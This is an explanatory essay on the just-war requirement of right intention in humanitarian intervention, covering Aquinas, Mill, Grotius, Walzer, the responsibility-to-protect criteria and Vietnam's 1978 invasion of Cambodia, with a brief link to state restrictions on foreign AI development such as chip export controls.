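# Right intention and mixed motives in humanitarian intervention, and what they imply for restrictions on foreign AI development

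## What is right intention, and how does it differ from motive?

Humanitarian intervention is the use of military force in another state, without its government's consent, to protect people there from grave abuse. States that intervene usually have interests of their own at stake. Suppose a government begins to massacre a minority within its borders. A neighbouring state invades, stops the killing and drives out the government. The old government was the neighbour's enemy, and the new one is its ally. Just-war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when and how states may fight, includes a requirement of right intention: a state must go to war to achieve its just cause, not use that cause as a pretext. Theorists disagree about whether the neighbour's gain means it has violated this requirement, and whether a violation would make the war wrong.

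In 1979 Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, and Tanzania fought in Uganda. Jeangène Vilmer (2007), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness*, describes both as wars of self-defence that ended mass abuse as a side effect. Self-defence can have this effect, he argues, because regimes that kill their own people are often dangerous to neighbouring countries too.

### Humanitarian intervention and the responsibility to protect

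The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* takes its standard definition from the scholar J. L. Holzgrefe. On this definition, humanitarian intervention is the threat or use of force across a border, by one or more states, aimed at preventing or ending widespread and grave violations of fundamental human rights. The victims are not citizens of the intervening state, which acts without the permission of the state whose territory it enters. Sanctions and diplomatic pressure fall outside the definition.

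Most definitions of humanitarian intervention require that the target state has not consented, but this requirement is contested. Coady (2002), in *The Ethics of Armed Humanitarian Intervention*, insists on it because violating another state's sovereignty is part of what makes intervention morally troubling. By this definition, the Australian-led force that entered East Timor in 1999 with Indonesia's agreement was not an intervention. Pattison's doctoral thesis, *Legitimacy and Humanitarian Intervention* (2006), counts it as a humanitarian intervention, because the troops need only act against somebody's wishes, such as those of the militias responsible for the crisis. Indonesia also agreed largely under duress.

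The responsibility to protect is a political doctrine that grew out of the same debate. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, set up by the Canadian government, proposed it in 2001. The doctrine holds that a state has a duty to protect its own people, and that if it fails them, other states acquire a responsibility to respond. At a United Nations summit in 2005, heads of state and government accepted the principle for genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. According to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, the version they adopted omitted some of the commission's proposals.

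### The conditions for resort to war

For military intervention the commission adopted six conditions that just-war theorists had long applied to war in general:

- Just cause: there is a wrong or threat grave enough to justify resort to force. The commission set the bar at large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing.
- Legitimate authority: the decision comes from a body entitled to make it. For interventions the usual quarrel is over whether the UN Security Council has to approve.
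- Right intention: the state fights for the sake of the just cause.
- Last resort: the state has first explored the alternatives to force.
- Proportionality: the harm the war will do is not excessive in relation to the good it can achieve.
- Prospect of success: the war has a reasonable chance of achieving its aim.

These six conditions govern the decision to go to war, while separate rules govern how armies fight once war has begun. In the traditional theory, a state must meet "each and every one" of the six, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

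Right intention is the only condition that depends on what the state is trying to do. In the opening example, the massacre gives the neighbour a just cause whatever the neighbour wants. Jeangène Vilmer disputes that just cause and right intention are separate conditions. On his view, anyone who calls a massacre the just cause of an intervention is already saying that the intervener acts to end it, so a further requirement of right intention adds nothing. But that holds only if "cause" means whatever moved the state to fight. Just-war theorists generally mean a wrong that exists whether or not anyone responds to it, and a state can have a just cause in that sense while fighting for something else.

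### Intention, motive and outcome

An agent's intention is what it aims to bring about by acting, including the means it chooses. Its motive is the further reason or desire that leads it to pursue that aim. The outcome is what results from the action.

Pattison illustrates the difference between intention and motive with a state that intervenes to end a crisis across its border because it wants fewer refugees to arrive. Its intention is humanitarian and its motive is self-interested. A state that invades to set up a puppet government has no humanitarian intention, even if the resulting stability reduces suffering.

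An action can have a good outcome that nobody intended, or fail to achieve the good outcome that was intended. A burglar who sets off an alarm may wake the family next door in time to escape a fire, but nobody would call the burglary a rescue. The legal scholar Fernando Tesón, whom Pattison cites, makes the same point about the Falklands war of 1982, which led to democracy in Argentina even though Margaret Thatcher did not send the fleet to free the Argentines. By contrast, the 1992 intervention in Somalia aimed to relieve suffering and arguably failed to.

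Mixed motives are protective and self-interested reasons behind the same act. Coady regards them as a permanent feature of international affairs and of everything else people do. Their presence alone does not determine what a state intends. The neighbouring state might set out to stop the massacre and merely welcome the friendly government that follows. It might set out to stop the massacre because it expects the survivors to be grateful. Or it might set out to install its friends, with the end of the massacre as a by-product. The state lacks a protective intention only in the last case, but a newspaper could fairly report all three as wars with mixed motives.

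Much of the literature does not distinguish intention from motive. Coady defines "humanitarian" by the intervener's primary motive. Jeangène Vilmer takes right intention to require, in part, the absence of self-interested motives, and then objects that no state could meet that standard. Bellamy (2004), in *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention*, criticizes the debate for focusing on motives and outcomes, and returns to the classic just-war tradition's emphasis on intentions. According to *Intending war rightly* (2016), recent discussions have left the whole concept "obscure and difficult to apply". The distinction matters because almost every intervention in history fails the test if right intention forbids self-interested motives, but a state can want something for itself and still pass if the test concerns only what the state sets out to do.

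### Mill's drowning man

Mill gave the best-known statement of the distinction in a footnote to *Utilitarianism*. He had written that a person who saves someone from drowning does what is morally right, whether out of duty or in the hope of payment. The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected with a counterexample in which a tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant pulls him out to torture him. Davies suggested that calling this rescue morally right would hardly be clear thinking, so the rightness of a rescue must depend on its motive.

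Mill agreed about the tyrant but denied that motive had anything to do with it. He argued that the tyrant and the benevolent rescuer perform different acts, because the tyrant pulls the man out of the water only as a necessary first step in torturing him to death. The two therefore differ in intention, which Mill defined as what a person wills to do. Motive is the feeling that makes the person will it. Mill wrote that "the morality of the action depends entirely upon the intention", and that when motive makes no difference to the act, it makes none to the act's morality. Motive does make a great difference to our opinion of the person, especially if it reveals a settled disposition likely to produce useful or harmful acts.

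Philosophers still argue over the footnote. Ridge (2002), in *Mill's Intentions and Motives*, finds it puzzling at first sight that a utilitarian would say this, since a motive can affect an action's consequences just as an intention can. Dancy (2000), in *Mill's Puzzling Footnote*, discusses several possible readings.

The useful part for judging wars is Mill's proviso that the motive must make no difference to the act. The neighbouring state's hope for a friendly government is a motive if, without that hope, the state would still send the same troops, give them the same orders and bring them home on the same day. But if it plans to keep opposition candidates off the ballot, or to hold the capital until its friends control the ministries, those plans are part of what it wills to do, and its rescue starts to resemble the tyrant's.

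Tesón draws the line slightly differently. In the passage Pattison quotes, a motive is a further goal that the agent wants to achieve through the intended act, as when someone rescues a stranger in order to look like a hero in the local newspaper. Torture was also a further goal of Mill's tyrant, so this wording would seem to make it a motive, whereas Mill treated it as part of the intention. Mill's version has the advantage of directing attention to the rest of the agent's plan.

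### Whose intention?

Blum and Goldberg (2014) remark in *War for the Wrong Reasons* that intentions are most naturally attributed to individuals. The tyrant is one man with one plan, whereas a state has a cabinet, a legislature, an army and an electorate.

Pattison thinks a state's motives are very hard to determine and its intentions much less so. If only the ruling elite's motives count, an otherwise obvious rescue would not count as humanitarian just because the president wanted glory or votes. If every citizen's motives count too, the state's motive is impossibly complex. Either way, it is hard to find out what motivated anyone. Pattison thinks intentions are easier because the ruling elite's aims can stand for the state's, and observers can infer those aims from what leaders say, what they decide and how they have behaved before. Pattison (2026), in *The Ethics of Intervention in Iran*,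 an essay on that year's American and Israeli strikes, adds that criminal law rarely relies on motives to decide whether someone has broken the law and considers them mainly at sentencing.

The contrast is a little too neat, because members of the same ruling elite can have different intentions. Suppose one minister votes for the war to end the massacre, another votes for it to install an ally, and both approve the same order to cross the border. The order doesn't show which intention is the state's. Their disagreement becomes visible when the killing stops and they have to decide whether to bring the troops home. Until then, the state may have no single intention. Anyone who infers a government's intention from its decisions will therefore learn most after the war has started, although the moral question is most pressing beforehand.

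### Three views

Pattison makes a humanitarian intention part of the definition of humanitarian intervention but denies that it helps to justify the intervention. A man who tries to free a prisoner, knowing that he will fail and that the guards will torture her for it, has a good intention but acts wrongly. This shows that a good intention is not enough, which nobody in the just-war tradition disputes. Whether a war can be just without a good intention is a separate question, and the main positions on it are these.

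The necessity view is that an intervention without right intention is unjust. Its defenders, who often draw on Thomas Aquinas, need not require that protection be the only aim. Many accept a primary purpose test, under which it must be the main aim.

On the irrelevance view, intentions and motives do not determine whether an intervention is permissible, meaning not morally wrong. They may still matter to how we judge the intervener.

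According to the evidence view, intentions matter because they help predict how an intervener will act. A commenter on the blog post *Intention and Impermissibility* (2007) credits the philosopher T. M. Scanlon with this point, under the name "predictive significance".

According to McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, moral philosophers broadly agreed until about forty years earlier that an agent's intention can affect whether an act is permissible. He judges that this consensus has since dissolved.

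The same question arises for AI controls, the measures one state uses to limit AI development in another. The most familiar are the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Most AI controls involve no troops and meet none of the definitions of humanitarian intervention above. But a state may call a restriction a safety measure while gaining a lead over a rival from it. Its critics will then ask what it set out to do, why, and whether the answer affects whether it was right, just as people ask about the neighbouring state.

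## Why do some theorists say right intention is necessary?

The view that right intention is necessary is much older than the idea of humanitarian intervention. Christian writers developed it while asking whether anyone could wage war without sin, and their answer depended largely on the fighters' state of mind.

### Augustine and Aquinas

Around the year 400, Augustine, bishop of Hippo in North Africa, wrote *Reply to Faustus the Manichaean* in answer to the Manichaeans, a rival religious movement that objected to the wars of Moses. He argues that the real evils in war are love of violence, revengeful cruelty, implacable enmity and "the lust of power" (in Latin *libido dominandi*, which also means the lust for domination). To the objection that people die in war, he answers that they would soon have died anyway, and he calls the objection "mere cowardly dislike".

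Two chapters later, Augustine says that Jesus's command to turn the other cheek requires "an inward disposition", not a bodily action, because virtue lies in the heart. A wrong intention therefore corrupts the person who fights. If two soldiers strike the same blow under the same orders, one may sin and the other may not, because their intentions differ.

Augustine also condemned whole wars for this vice. *St. Augustine on Peace and War* quotes his description of conquest as "robbery on a huge scale", in which a state subdues one neighbour after another out of mere lust of power. But the victims have done the conqueror no wrong, so the conqueror lacks a just cause as well as a right intention. The passage therefore doesn't show what Augustine would say about a state that has a just cause but fights for power.

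Thomas Aquinas dealt with that case in the thirteenth century. In the part of his *Summa Theologiae* translated as New Advent's *Question 40. War*, he names three things that a just war needs: the authority of a sovereign, a just cause and a rightful intention, by which those who fight "intend the advancement of good, or the avoidance of evil". He adds that even if a legitimate authority declares a war for a just cause, the war may still "be rendered unlawful through a wicked intention". In this original form of the necessity view, a wrong intention corrupts the war itself as well as the people who fight it.

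Aquinas gives little argument for requiring right intention. He quotes Augustine's list of evils, which are mostly passions, such as cruelty and vengefulness, rather than aims. Steinhoff (2020), in *The indispensable mental element of justification*, observes that the later scholastics also did not clearly separate intentions from motivations and emotions. Modern writers in the theological tradition still disagree about how far the requirement extends. Steinhoff names Nigel Biggar and Christopher Eberle as extending it to motivations or emotions, whereas James Murphy gives motives an indirect role at best. *America*'s review of Murphy's book, *War's Ends* (2015), praises him for explaining that intention is not motive, and says that even many proponents of just war misunderstand the requirement.

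Later writers worried less about the ruler's soul and more about pretexts. Nardin (2000), in *The Moral Basis of Humanitarian Intervention*, traces this worry to Pope Innocent IV, who held in the thirteenth century that Christians could use force to uphold natural law in non-Christian kingdoms. Innocent expected Christian rulers to misuse this principle as a pretext for conquest, so he insisted that they first obtain the pope's authorization. Three centuries later, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria asked whether cannibalism and human sacrifice justified the conquest of America. He allowed outsiders to defend the victims, even uninvited. But the Spaniards had to stop fighting once they had achieved that goal, and they could not seize the Indians' property or overthrow their governments.

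Vitoria's limits apply to what an army does, which outsiders can observe. They also separate honest rescuers from conquerors fairly well, because a ruler who only wants to save the victims loses nothing by accepting the limits. In the eighteenth century, the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel thought limits of this kind were not enough. He argued that letting one nation punish another for grave moral abuses would give religious zealots and fortune-seekers an excuse for war. He therefore allowed foreign help only for people who had already revolted and asked for it.

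### How much self-interest is too much?

Modern writers disagree about how strict the right intention requirement should be. The strictest version is that the intervener have no interests of its own at stake. The primary purpose test is less strict, and the most lenient version requires only that protection be one of the intervener's real purposes, even if it is not the main one.

The requirement that interveners be completely disinterested appears more often in definitions and sceptics' arguments than in carefully considered theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some definitions of humanitarian intervention require purity of intention, and suggests that a philosopher like Kant or Aquinas might require it of any morally worthy act. Aquinas is a poor example, because he counts another state's refusal to return what it unjustly seized as a just cause for war, and a ruler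 who fights to recover his own province has an interest in winning.

People might reasonably want such a strict rule, because a state with something to gain has a reason to exaggerate the emergency and to leave once it has what it came for. But almost no intervention in history would meet it, and the political theorist Chris Brown argues that the rescuers' motives matter little to the victims in the moment. If France or the United States had acted effectively to end the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, the survivors would probably not have worried much about why.

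Brown's example is a strong argument against requiring pure motives. It also counts against the more lenient requirements, because a survivor who does not care whether the rescuer's motives were pure may not care whether rescue was the main purpose either. Defenders of those requirements have to explain why other people should care about the rescuer's purpose even if the survivors do not.

Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) revived just-war theory for a wide audience, is among the more lenient theorists on right intention. He looked for a clear case of humanitarian intervention and found only mixed ones, in which saving lives was one motive among several. He concluded that mixed motives don't by themselves count against an intervention, but are a reason to be sceptical and to examine the other motives closely.

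Walzer compared two wars. In 1898 the United States fought Spain in Cuba, where Spanish forces had driven much of the rural population into camps. American intervention ended that policy, but the United States occupied the island, kept a right to intervene again and did not recognize the Cuban rebels' government. Walzer declined to call this a humanitarian intervention. In 1971 India invaded East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where the Pakistani army was massacring Bengalis. India also wanted to weaken an old enemy and send millions of refugees home. Walzer considered this a better example of humanitarian intervention because all of India's motives pointed to the same course of action, which the Bengalis were also asking for. India defeated the Pakistani army, soon withdrew its troops and did not try to control the new state.

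Walzer asks whether the intervener's motives lead to the same actions and whether the victims want those actions, rather than ranking the motives. One objection to a lenient requirement is that a state could sincerely want to stop a massacre and also plan to annex a province. Walzer's test avoids this objection because the victims are not asking for annexation.

But then it is unclear what the protective purpose adds. Suppose India had done exactly the same things but had cared only about splitting Pakistan in two. The Bengalis would have been just as safe and free. If that war would have been equally justified, Walzer's agreement between motives and victims' wishes is enough, and the intervener doesn't need a protective purpose. Anyone who thinks it would have been less justified has to explain what was wrong with it.

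The philosopher Frances Kamm proposes an even weaker condition. According to *Kamm on Intention and Proportionality in War* (2014), she requires only that a state would not go to war without a just cause, even if it does not aim at that cause. The neighbouring state from the opening example would meet this condition if it invaded purely to install its friends but would never invade a country whose government was not massacring anyone. The paper agrees with Kamm in weakening the requirement but objects that she places no limits on why the state insists on having a just cause. The neighbour might insist on one out of respect for other countries' rights, or it might wait for a massacre to use as cover. Kamm's condition permits both, so it does little to rule out pretexts.

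### The primary purpose test

Coady takes the middle position, as did the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty when it proposed the responsibility to protect. In its 2001 report, the commission wrote that the primary purpose of an intervention "must be to halt or avert human suffering".

The commission then listed aims that no intervener may have from the outset, such as changing borders or advancing one armed group's claim to self-determination. Overthrowing a government is not a legitimate objective as such, although the intervener may need to disable the government's capacity to harm its own people. The intervener may have to occupy territory, but occupation must not be its aim, and it should commit from the start to returning the territory. If it can't return the territory, it should administer it temporarily under UN supervision.

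These prohibitions rule out much of what the ranking of purposes seems to rule out. A state that invades mostly to stop a massacre and partly to annex a border province passes a literal primary purpose test, but the commission would still reject the war because of the planned annexation. The commission otherwise accepted mixed motives as "a fact of life", including a state's wish to prevent refugee flows or keep terrorists and drug producers from finding a haven next door. Because intervention costs money and puts soldiers at risk, a government may even need to claim some self-interest to win support at home.

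To check an intervener's purpose from the outside, the commission suggested looking at three things:

- whether several states act together rather than one alone
- whether the people whom the intervention is supposed to help actually support it
- whether other countries in the region have had their opinions taken into account and support it

Some people the commission consulted wanted to make these into separate conditions. The commission treated them as parts of right intention.

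A similar test appeared in the 2004 report of the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed. The panel proposed five questions for the Security Council to consider before authorizing force. One of them, "proper purpose", was whether the action's primary purpose was clearly to halt or avert the threat in question, "whatever other purposes or motives may be involved". The panel meant its questions to cover force against any threat to states or people, not only intervention to protect foreigners, so a state could meet this criterion while acting entirely for its own security.

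Neither version became an agreed rule. Criteria for the use of force were among the proposals that governments left out at the 2005 summit.

Jeangène Vilmer considers the primary purpose test easy to refute, because nobody can know with certainty whether the humanitarian aim outweighs the others. He argues that the outward checks of collective action, the victims' consent and the region's consent also fail, given how international relations really work. His argument is plausible, since a powerful state can pressure its allies to join a coalition, and people hiding from militias cannot hold a vote. Governments in the region may also be friends of the one doing the killing, in which case their disapproval is weak evidence of the intervener's motives.

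These are good reasons not to treat any of the checks as proof, but weaker reasons to ignore them, since few tests of anyone's purpose offer certainty and courts judge intentions on less evidence. A more serious problem is that "primary" is ambiguous. It could mean that the neighbouring state would invade to protect the minority even if it had nothing to gain. It could also mean that the state will put protection first whenever protection conflicts with its other aims. A government whose voters refuse to pay for a purely charitable war does not meet the first definition, yet it may still put the minority's safety ahead of everything else once it has invaded.

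The commission cannot have meant the first, given what it wrote about the need to claim some self-interest. The second meaning fits its report better and partly answers Jeangène Vilmer, because observers can apply it without weighing the government's motives against one another. They only have to know which aim the government would give up if its aims conflicted. Before the war, they would still be guessing at the government's plan, but governments leave evidence of their plans in orders, budgets and promises to allies.

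### Intention rather than motive or outcome

Bellamy argues for a return to intentions, against two rival views. The more popular one, according to *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention*, is that humanitarian motives make an intervention legitimate. Supporters of the other view say humanitarian outcomes matter more, and point to Vietnam's removal of the Khmer Rouge.

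Bellamy's position is appealing largely because the other two have defects. If legitimacy depends on motives, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia was illegitimate because Vietnam was chiefly concerned with its own security. If it depends on outcomes, nobody can tell whether an intervention is legitimate until it is over, and an invader that ends a massacre by accident is judged the same as one that intended to end it. Intention can be judged when the troops set out, because there is already a plan to examine, and a government can have the right intention without being selfless.

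But this doesn't fully settle the Vietnamese case, because whether Vietnam had a protective intention depends on how one describes its aim. Vietnam set out to remove the Khmer Rouge, and removing them ended the killing. Someone who describes the aim as "removing the regime that was killing Cambodians" will say that Vietnam had a protective intention, while someone who describes it as "removing a hostile regime on the border" will say that it did not. Both descriptions fit the same orders. It helps a little to ask, as Mill did in his exchange with Davies, what else was in the plan. Vietnam kept troops in Cambodia for a decade, so there is much to examine beyond the removal itself.

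Bellamy's position also does not establish that a war is wrong when right intention is missing. An opponent can agree that intentions are worth examining because they tell us more than motives and are available sooner than outcomes, but still say that what matters is whether the intervener's conduct is likely to help.

### Motives that the victims could accept

In *Intending war rightly* (*Review of International Studies*, 2016), Eric Grynaviski argues that four traditional accounts of right intention fail because they rely on private reasons rather than public ones. Public reasons are those that people can offer to others who do not share their interests or beliefs. On his account, an intention is right only if the group it is supposed to help could endorse the motives behind it, and the intervener could endorse the opportunities that the war gives the group.

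This makes the kind of self-interest matter more than the amount. The minority in the opening example could readily accept a neighbour that wants a quiet border, fewer refugees or gratitude, but could hardly accept one that wants to put the minority's oil fields under foreign control. The primary purpose test would allow the neighbour to seek control of the oil as a secondary aim, while a requirement of complete disinterestedness would forbid it from wanting even a quiet border.

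The second half of the account protects the intervener. A persecuted minority may want to use its rescue to expel the majority from its villages, or to declare independence. If the intervener cannot endorse what the minority will be free to do, the two do not share a common project, and the intervener should not go to war on the minority's behalf.

The account gives defenders of the necessity view an answer to Brown. On this view, right intention concerns the intervener's attitude toward the people whose lives will depend on the intervention, and it would matter to them even if they were too frightened to ask about it. But desperate people will accept almost any motive in a rescuer, so a test based on their actual acceptance would exclude very little. If the test instead asks what they would accept under fairer conditions, an outsider has to work out the answer for them, and that outsider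 will most likely be the intervener. A persecuted group may also disagree about who speaks for it. The victims' endorsement is still a better guide to which interests are harmless than the size of those interests, but someone other than the intervener needs to judge that endorsement.

### Does the requirement add anything?

Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins argued in 2016 that right intention is either redundant or faces serious problems. They distinguish two ways of understanding it. On the first, a state has right intention if it plans to achieve its just cause while obeying the other principles of just war. Purves and Jenkins reply that the condition of prospect of success already covers this. The commission defines success as halting or averting the atrocities that prompted the intervention, so a plan that neglects them will probably not succeed. If the neighbouring state plans to secure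 the capital for its friends first and deal with the massacre later, it is less likely to save the minority, and its invasion may fail the condition for that reason alone.

On the other understanding, a state has right intention only if the motives that explain why it goes to war are of the right kind. This adds a further requirement, since a state could be almost certain to succeed and still fail the test. But Purves and Jenkins think it may lead to an infinite regress. The neighbour invades to end the massacre. If one must also ask why it wants to end the massacre, the answer may be that it wants a stable border. One can then ask why it wants a stable border, so the requirement needs a principled point at which to stop asking.

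In *A Critique of the Right Intention Condition* (2016), Janzen concludes that the condition adds nothing essential to our assessment of wars and that theorists should drop it. Steinhoff reads Purves and Jenkins as wanting to drop it too.

The regress seems less threatening to theorists who require a right intention but not a right motive, because they can stop at the agent's plan. But the charge of redundancy is aimed at their view. To answer it, they need an example of a war that has good prospects of success but a bad plan. Suppose the neighbour intends to end the massacre in the first month and annex the border province in the second. The war will very probably save the minority, so it meets the commission's requirement on prospects of success. Purves and Jenkins can respond that the annexation violates other principles of just war, or that it is one of the harms to be weighed in judging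 proportionality. Either response may explain why the war is unjust without a separate appeal to intention.

That response works for an outsider judging the war, but less well for the government deciding whether to fight. The government doesn't need to forecast whether it will annex the province, because that is its own decision. It is strange to tell a government to estimate the probability of its own misconduct when one could simply tell it not to plan any. A requirement of right intention rules out such plans directly, which is a reason to keep it on the list even if every war that violates it also violates another requirement.

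Steinhoff (2018), in *Right Intention*, also appeals to guidance, arguing that prospects of success and proportionality cannot guide action properly without a separate criterion. But he uses "right intention" in an unusual sense, to mean that those who go to war must know that the other conditions for a justified war are satisfied. In his example from self-defence, Jill murders Earl in a restaurant because she doesn't like his nose. She doesn't know that Earl was about to murder someone else and that shooting him was the only way to prevent it. Most legal writers deny that Jill was justified, and Steinhoff agrees.

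Steinhoff also thinks war would be impossible to justify if only the facts mattered, because in principle there is nearly always a milder way to stop a dictator. For instance, if the dictator's enemies knew all his secrets, they could phone him, list the location of every bunker and frighten him into negotiating. Nobody knows that much, but if only the facts matter, ignorance is no excuse for going to war. Steinhoff concludes that justification must depend partly on what the agent has good reason to believe.

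Steinhoff's knowledge requirement may well be right, but it does not support the view that right intention is necessary. The neighbouring state would satisfy the requirement if it knew that a massacre was under way, that only force could stop it and that its invasion would succeed, even if it invaded solely to install its friends. Steinhoff accepts this kind of result, since he argues that only a knowledge requirement will work, not a requirement of good intentions.

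A more direct defence of the necessity view holds that people have a right not to be killed with bad intentions. Steinhoff reports this defence but does not rely on it. It avoids the charge of redundancy, because the wrong does not depend on the war's prospects or on how much harm it does. It also recalls Aquinas's view that a wicked intention can make a war wrong even when it meets the other conditions. But it shifts the complaint from the minority, who are alive and may be grateful, to the people the intervener kills, including bystanders who die when a bomb misses its target.

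Defenders of the necessity view must therefore say that such a bystander is wronged further if the government that sent the bomber wanted to gain an ally rather than end the massacre, even though the bomb, the target and the number of lives saved are the same. *Deploying Racist Soldiers* denies this, arguing that reasons for going to war or killing in war matter only because they affect how people act.

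## Why do others say intentions do not decide whether an intervention is permissible?

In the seventeenth century, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius drew on the same authorities as Aquinas but denied that a wicked intention makes a just war unjust. The view that intentions are irrelevant to permissibility dates back at least to his book, although its modern defenders argue for it differently.

### Grotius on bad motives and just wars

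In *De iure belli ac pacis* (*The Rights of War and Peace*, 1625), Grotius separates the causes that justify a war from the causes that persuade someone to fight it. Alexander the Great justified his war on Persia as revenge for Persian wrongs against the Greeks, but he wanted glory, empire and riches. Grotius says that rulers who have a motive for war but no justification are like robbers. He later considers people who have a justification but fight mainly for some other reason.

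Someone who goes to war to enforce a right may care more about honour or profit than about that right, or may enjoy other people's suffering. Grotius cites the orator Aristides, who said that the Phocians deserved their destruction but that Philip of Macedon did not act well in destroying them, because he claimed to be serving religion while really enlarging his empire. Grotius then quotes the list of evils from Augustine that Aquinas also quoted. For Grotius, a person who acts from these passions has sinned, but if the war has a justifying cause, the passions do not make the war itself unjust, and the victor owes no restitution for it.

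The distinction affects whether a victor owes restitution. If a bad motive made an otherwise just war unjust, the defeated side could demand compensation. Grotius says it cannot, because the victor's bad motive is a sin but does not change what the two sides owe each other.

An abridged English translation, *On the Unjust Causes of War*, blurs this by describing wars that begin justly but in which the intentions of those waging them later become unjust. The Latin has no such restriction and also covers someone who had the wrong motive from the start.

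Grotius is much stricter about causes than about motives. He rejects fear of a neighbour's power as a ground for war unless it is morally certain that the neighbour also means harm. He also rejects the wish to rule people against their will for their own good, so a conqueror who sincerely wants to improve his subjects still has no just cause.

### The argument from the victims

Grotius was concerned with what enemies can claim from each other. Modern defenders of the irrelevance view start instead with the people whom an intervention could save. Their argument has four steps:

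1. People facing a massacre have a claim to rescue because of what their attackers are doing to them. The claim does not depend on what a rescuer thinks.
2. Sometimes the only state willing to rescue them has selfish reasons for doing so. A rule that forbids it to act leaves them to die.
3. The victims then pay for a fault that belongs to someone else.
4. The rescuer's selfishness is therefore a reason to think less of the rescuer, but not a reason to forbid the rescue.

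Helen Frowe gives a version of this argument in *Judging armed humanitarian intervention* (2014). She proposes two main criteria for a permissible intervention. First, it must have a sound justification, which roughly means that only military force can avert widespread and serious violations of people's rights, and that the force is proportionate. Second, it must be reasonable to expect the interveners' actions to help. A state can meet the first criterion before the war starts, while the second applies largely to how it fights.

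Frowe defends the second criterion against Bellamy's suggestion that the interveners' intentions are central. She thinks theories focused on intentions make the same mistake as theories focused on motives, because both put the intervener's moral character ahead of the interests of the people who need help. Bellamy could reply that an intention is a plan, not a character trait, but Frowe's second criterion already covers what the intervener will do to carry out its plan.

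She claims only that when someone can act to avert significant suffering, imperfect intentions or motives do not make it impermissible to do so. She can still hold that intentions and motives matter elsewhere in ethics, including to whether other acts are permissible, and she can defend a rescue without defending a general theory of their role.

The second step of the argument works only if no better rescuer is available. Suppose two states are ready to stop the massacre, one for selfish reasons and the other wanting nothing in return. Forbidding the selfish state to act would not harm the victims, so the argument gives no reason to allow it. Someone who holds the irrelevance view would still say that the selfish state may intervene if it would be equally effective. That stronger claim needs support from something other than the victims' interests.

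The victims' claim to rescue also cannot settle what an intervener owes to bystanders who have not asked for rescue and whom it may accidentally kill. Those who think intentions are irrelevant reply that proportionality limits how much harm the intervener may do to bystanders, whatever its intentions.

### Vietnam in Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from 1975. In less than four years, their executions, forced labour and famine killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, about a fifth or more of the population. They also raided Vietnam and massacred villagers near the border. On 25 December 1978 Vietnam launched a full invasion. Its army took the capital, Phnom Penh, two weeks later.

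Vietnam told the UN Security Council that there had been two separate wars, and did not claim to have invaded to save Cambodians. In one war, it said, Vietnam had defended itself against attacks across its border, and in the other, Cambodians had risen up and overthrown their own government. The second part was largely fiction, since the Vietnamese army had done most of the fighting. Vietnam wanted to end the raids and to replace an ally of China with a friendly government, and the government it installed was made up partly of Khmer Rouge defectors.

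*Books* (Hannay 2001), a review for Chatham House's magazine by a former British ambassador to the UN, includes this war among those that governments could reasonably have presented as primarily humanitarian. Vietnam had good reason not to present it that way. *Saving Strangers* (Wheeler 2000) argues that humanitarian justifications for force had no legitimacy during the Cold War. Most governments thought that international order depended on states not interfering in one another's affairs, even when some of them treated their own people terribly.

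After Vietnam invaded Cambodia, thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on foreign forces to leave, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. France's representative warned that it would be dangerous to treat a detestable regime as grounds for foreign intervention. China invaded northern Vietnam in retaliation in February 1979. The General Assembly called for a withdrawal from Cambodia that November. It also let the Khmer Rouge's representatives keep Cambodia's seat.

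None of this supports the necessity view. France's objection would have applied equally to a state that had invaded purely out of pity. China and the United States also had strategic reasons to oppose an ally of the Soviet Union. For the most part, the governments that condemned Vietnam denied that anyone was entitled to rescue Cambodians by force. They were not complaining that Vietnam had done so for the wrong reasons.

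### Wheeler's four conditions

Wheeler thinks that those governments were wrong, and offers a standard by which an intervention can count as humanitarian even if the intervener has other motives. He sets four threshold conditions:

- There is a supreme humanitarian emergency, in which only outside help can save people from killing or abuse on a massive scale.
- Force is a last resort.
- The force is proportionate.
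- There is a high probability that force will achieve a positive humanitarian outcome.

Wheeler prefers interveners to have humanitarian motives, but he does not make right intention a minimum requirement for humanitarian intervention. In his view, other motives disqualify an intervention only if they, or the means the intervener chooses because of them, undermine the humanitarian outcome.

Vietnam's intervention does well by this standard. The emergency was as grave as any since the Second World War, and no other government was preparing to end it. Vietnam's army was much stronger than the Khmer Rouge's, so its victory was likely. Proportionality is harder to judge. The guerrilla war that followed lasted throughout the 1980s and killed tens of thousands of people, but the regime had been killing several hundred thousand a year.

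One could also argue that Vietnam's motives did some damage later. Its wish to control the new government prolonged the occupation, which gave the Khmer Rouge a cause and foreign backers. Wheeler's rule would count this against Vietnam only if a less ambitious intervention would have served Cambodians better. That is uncertain, because an early withdrawal might well have brought the Khmer Rouge back to power.

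### Is self-interest a fault?

Jeangène Vilmer denies that self-interest is a fault, whereas the argument from the victims treats it as one that others should tolerate. He thinks that no state could be disinterested, given what intervention costs, and that no state should be. A state exists to protect its citizens and defend their interests, so a completely disinterested government would fail in its responsibility.

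The last claim goes too far. Governments send food and doctors to distant disasters without expecting anything in return, and few taxpayers regard this as a betrayal. The point is more persuasive when a government asks its own soldiers to die. Their families can reasonably ask what the war has to do with their country, and most of them will understand the answer if the government can point to a safer border.

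Jeangène Vilmer replaces disinterestedness with a rule of non-contradiction, which resembles Wheeler's. Under this rule, an intervener may have any interests that do not conflict with those of the people it is supposed to save. He would check this partly by the intervener's conduct, such as whether its troops secured the population before the oil wells, which weapons they used and whether they occupied the country for longer than necessary. He admits that a reliable verdict may take months or years. Before a war, governments have only the other traditional conditions to go by, such as a reasonable prospect of success.

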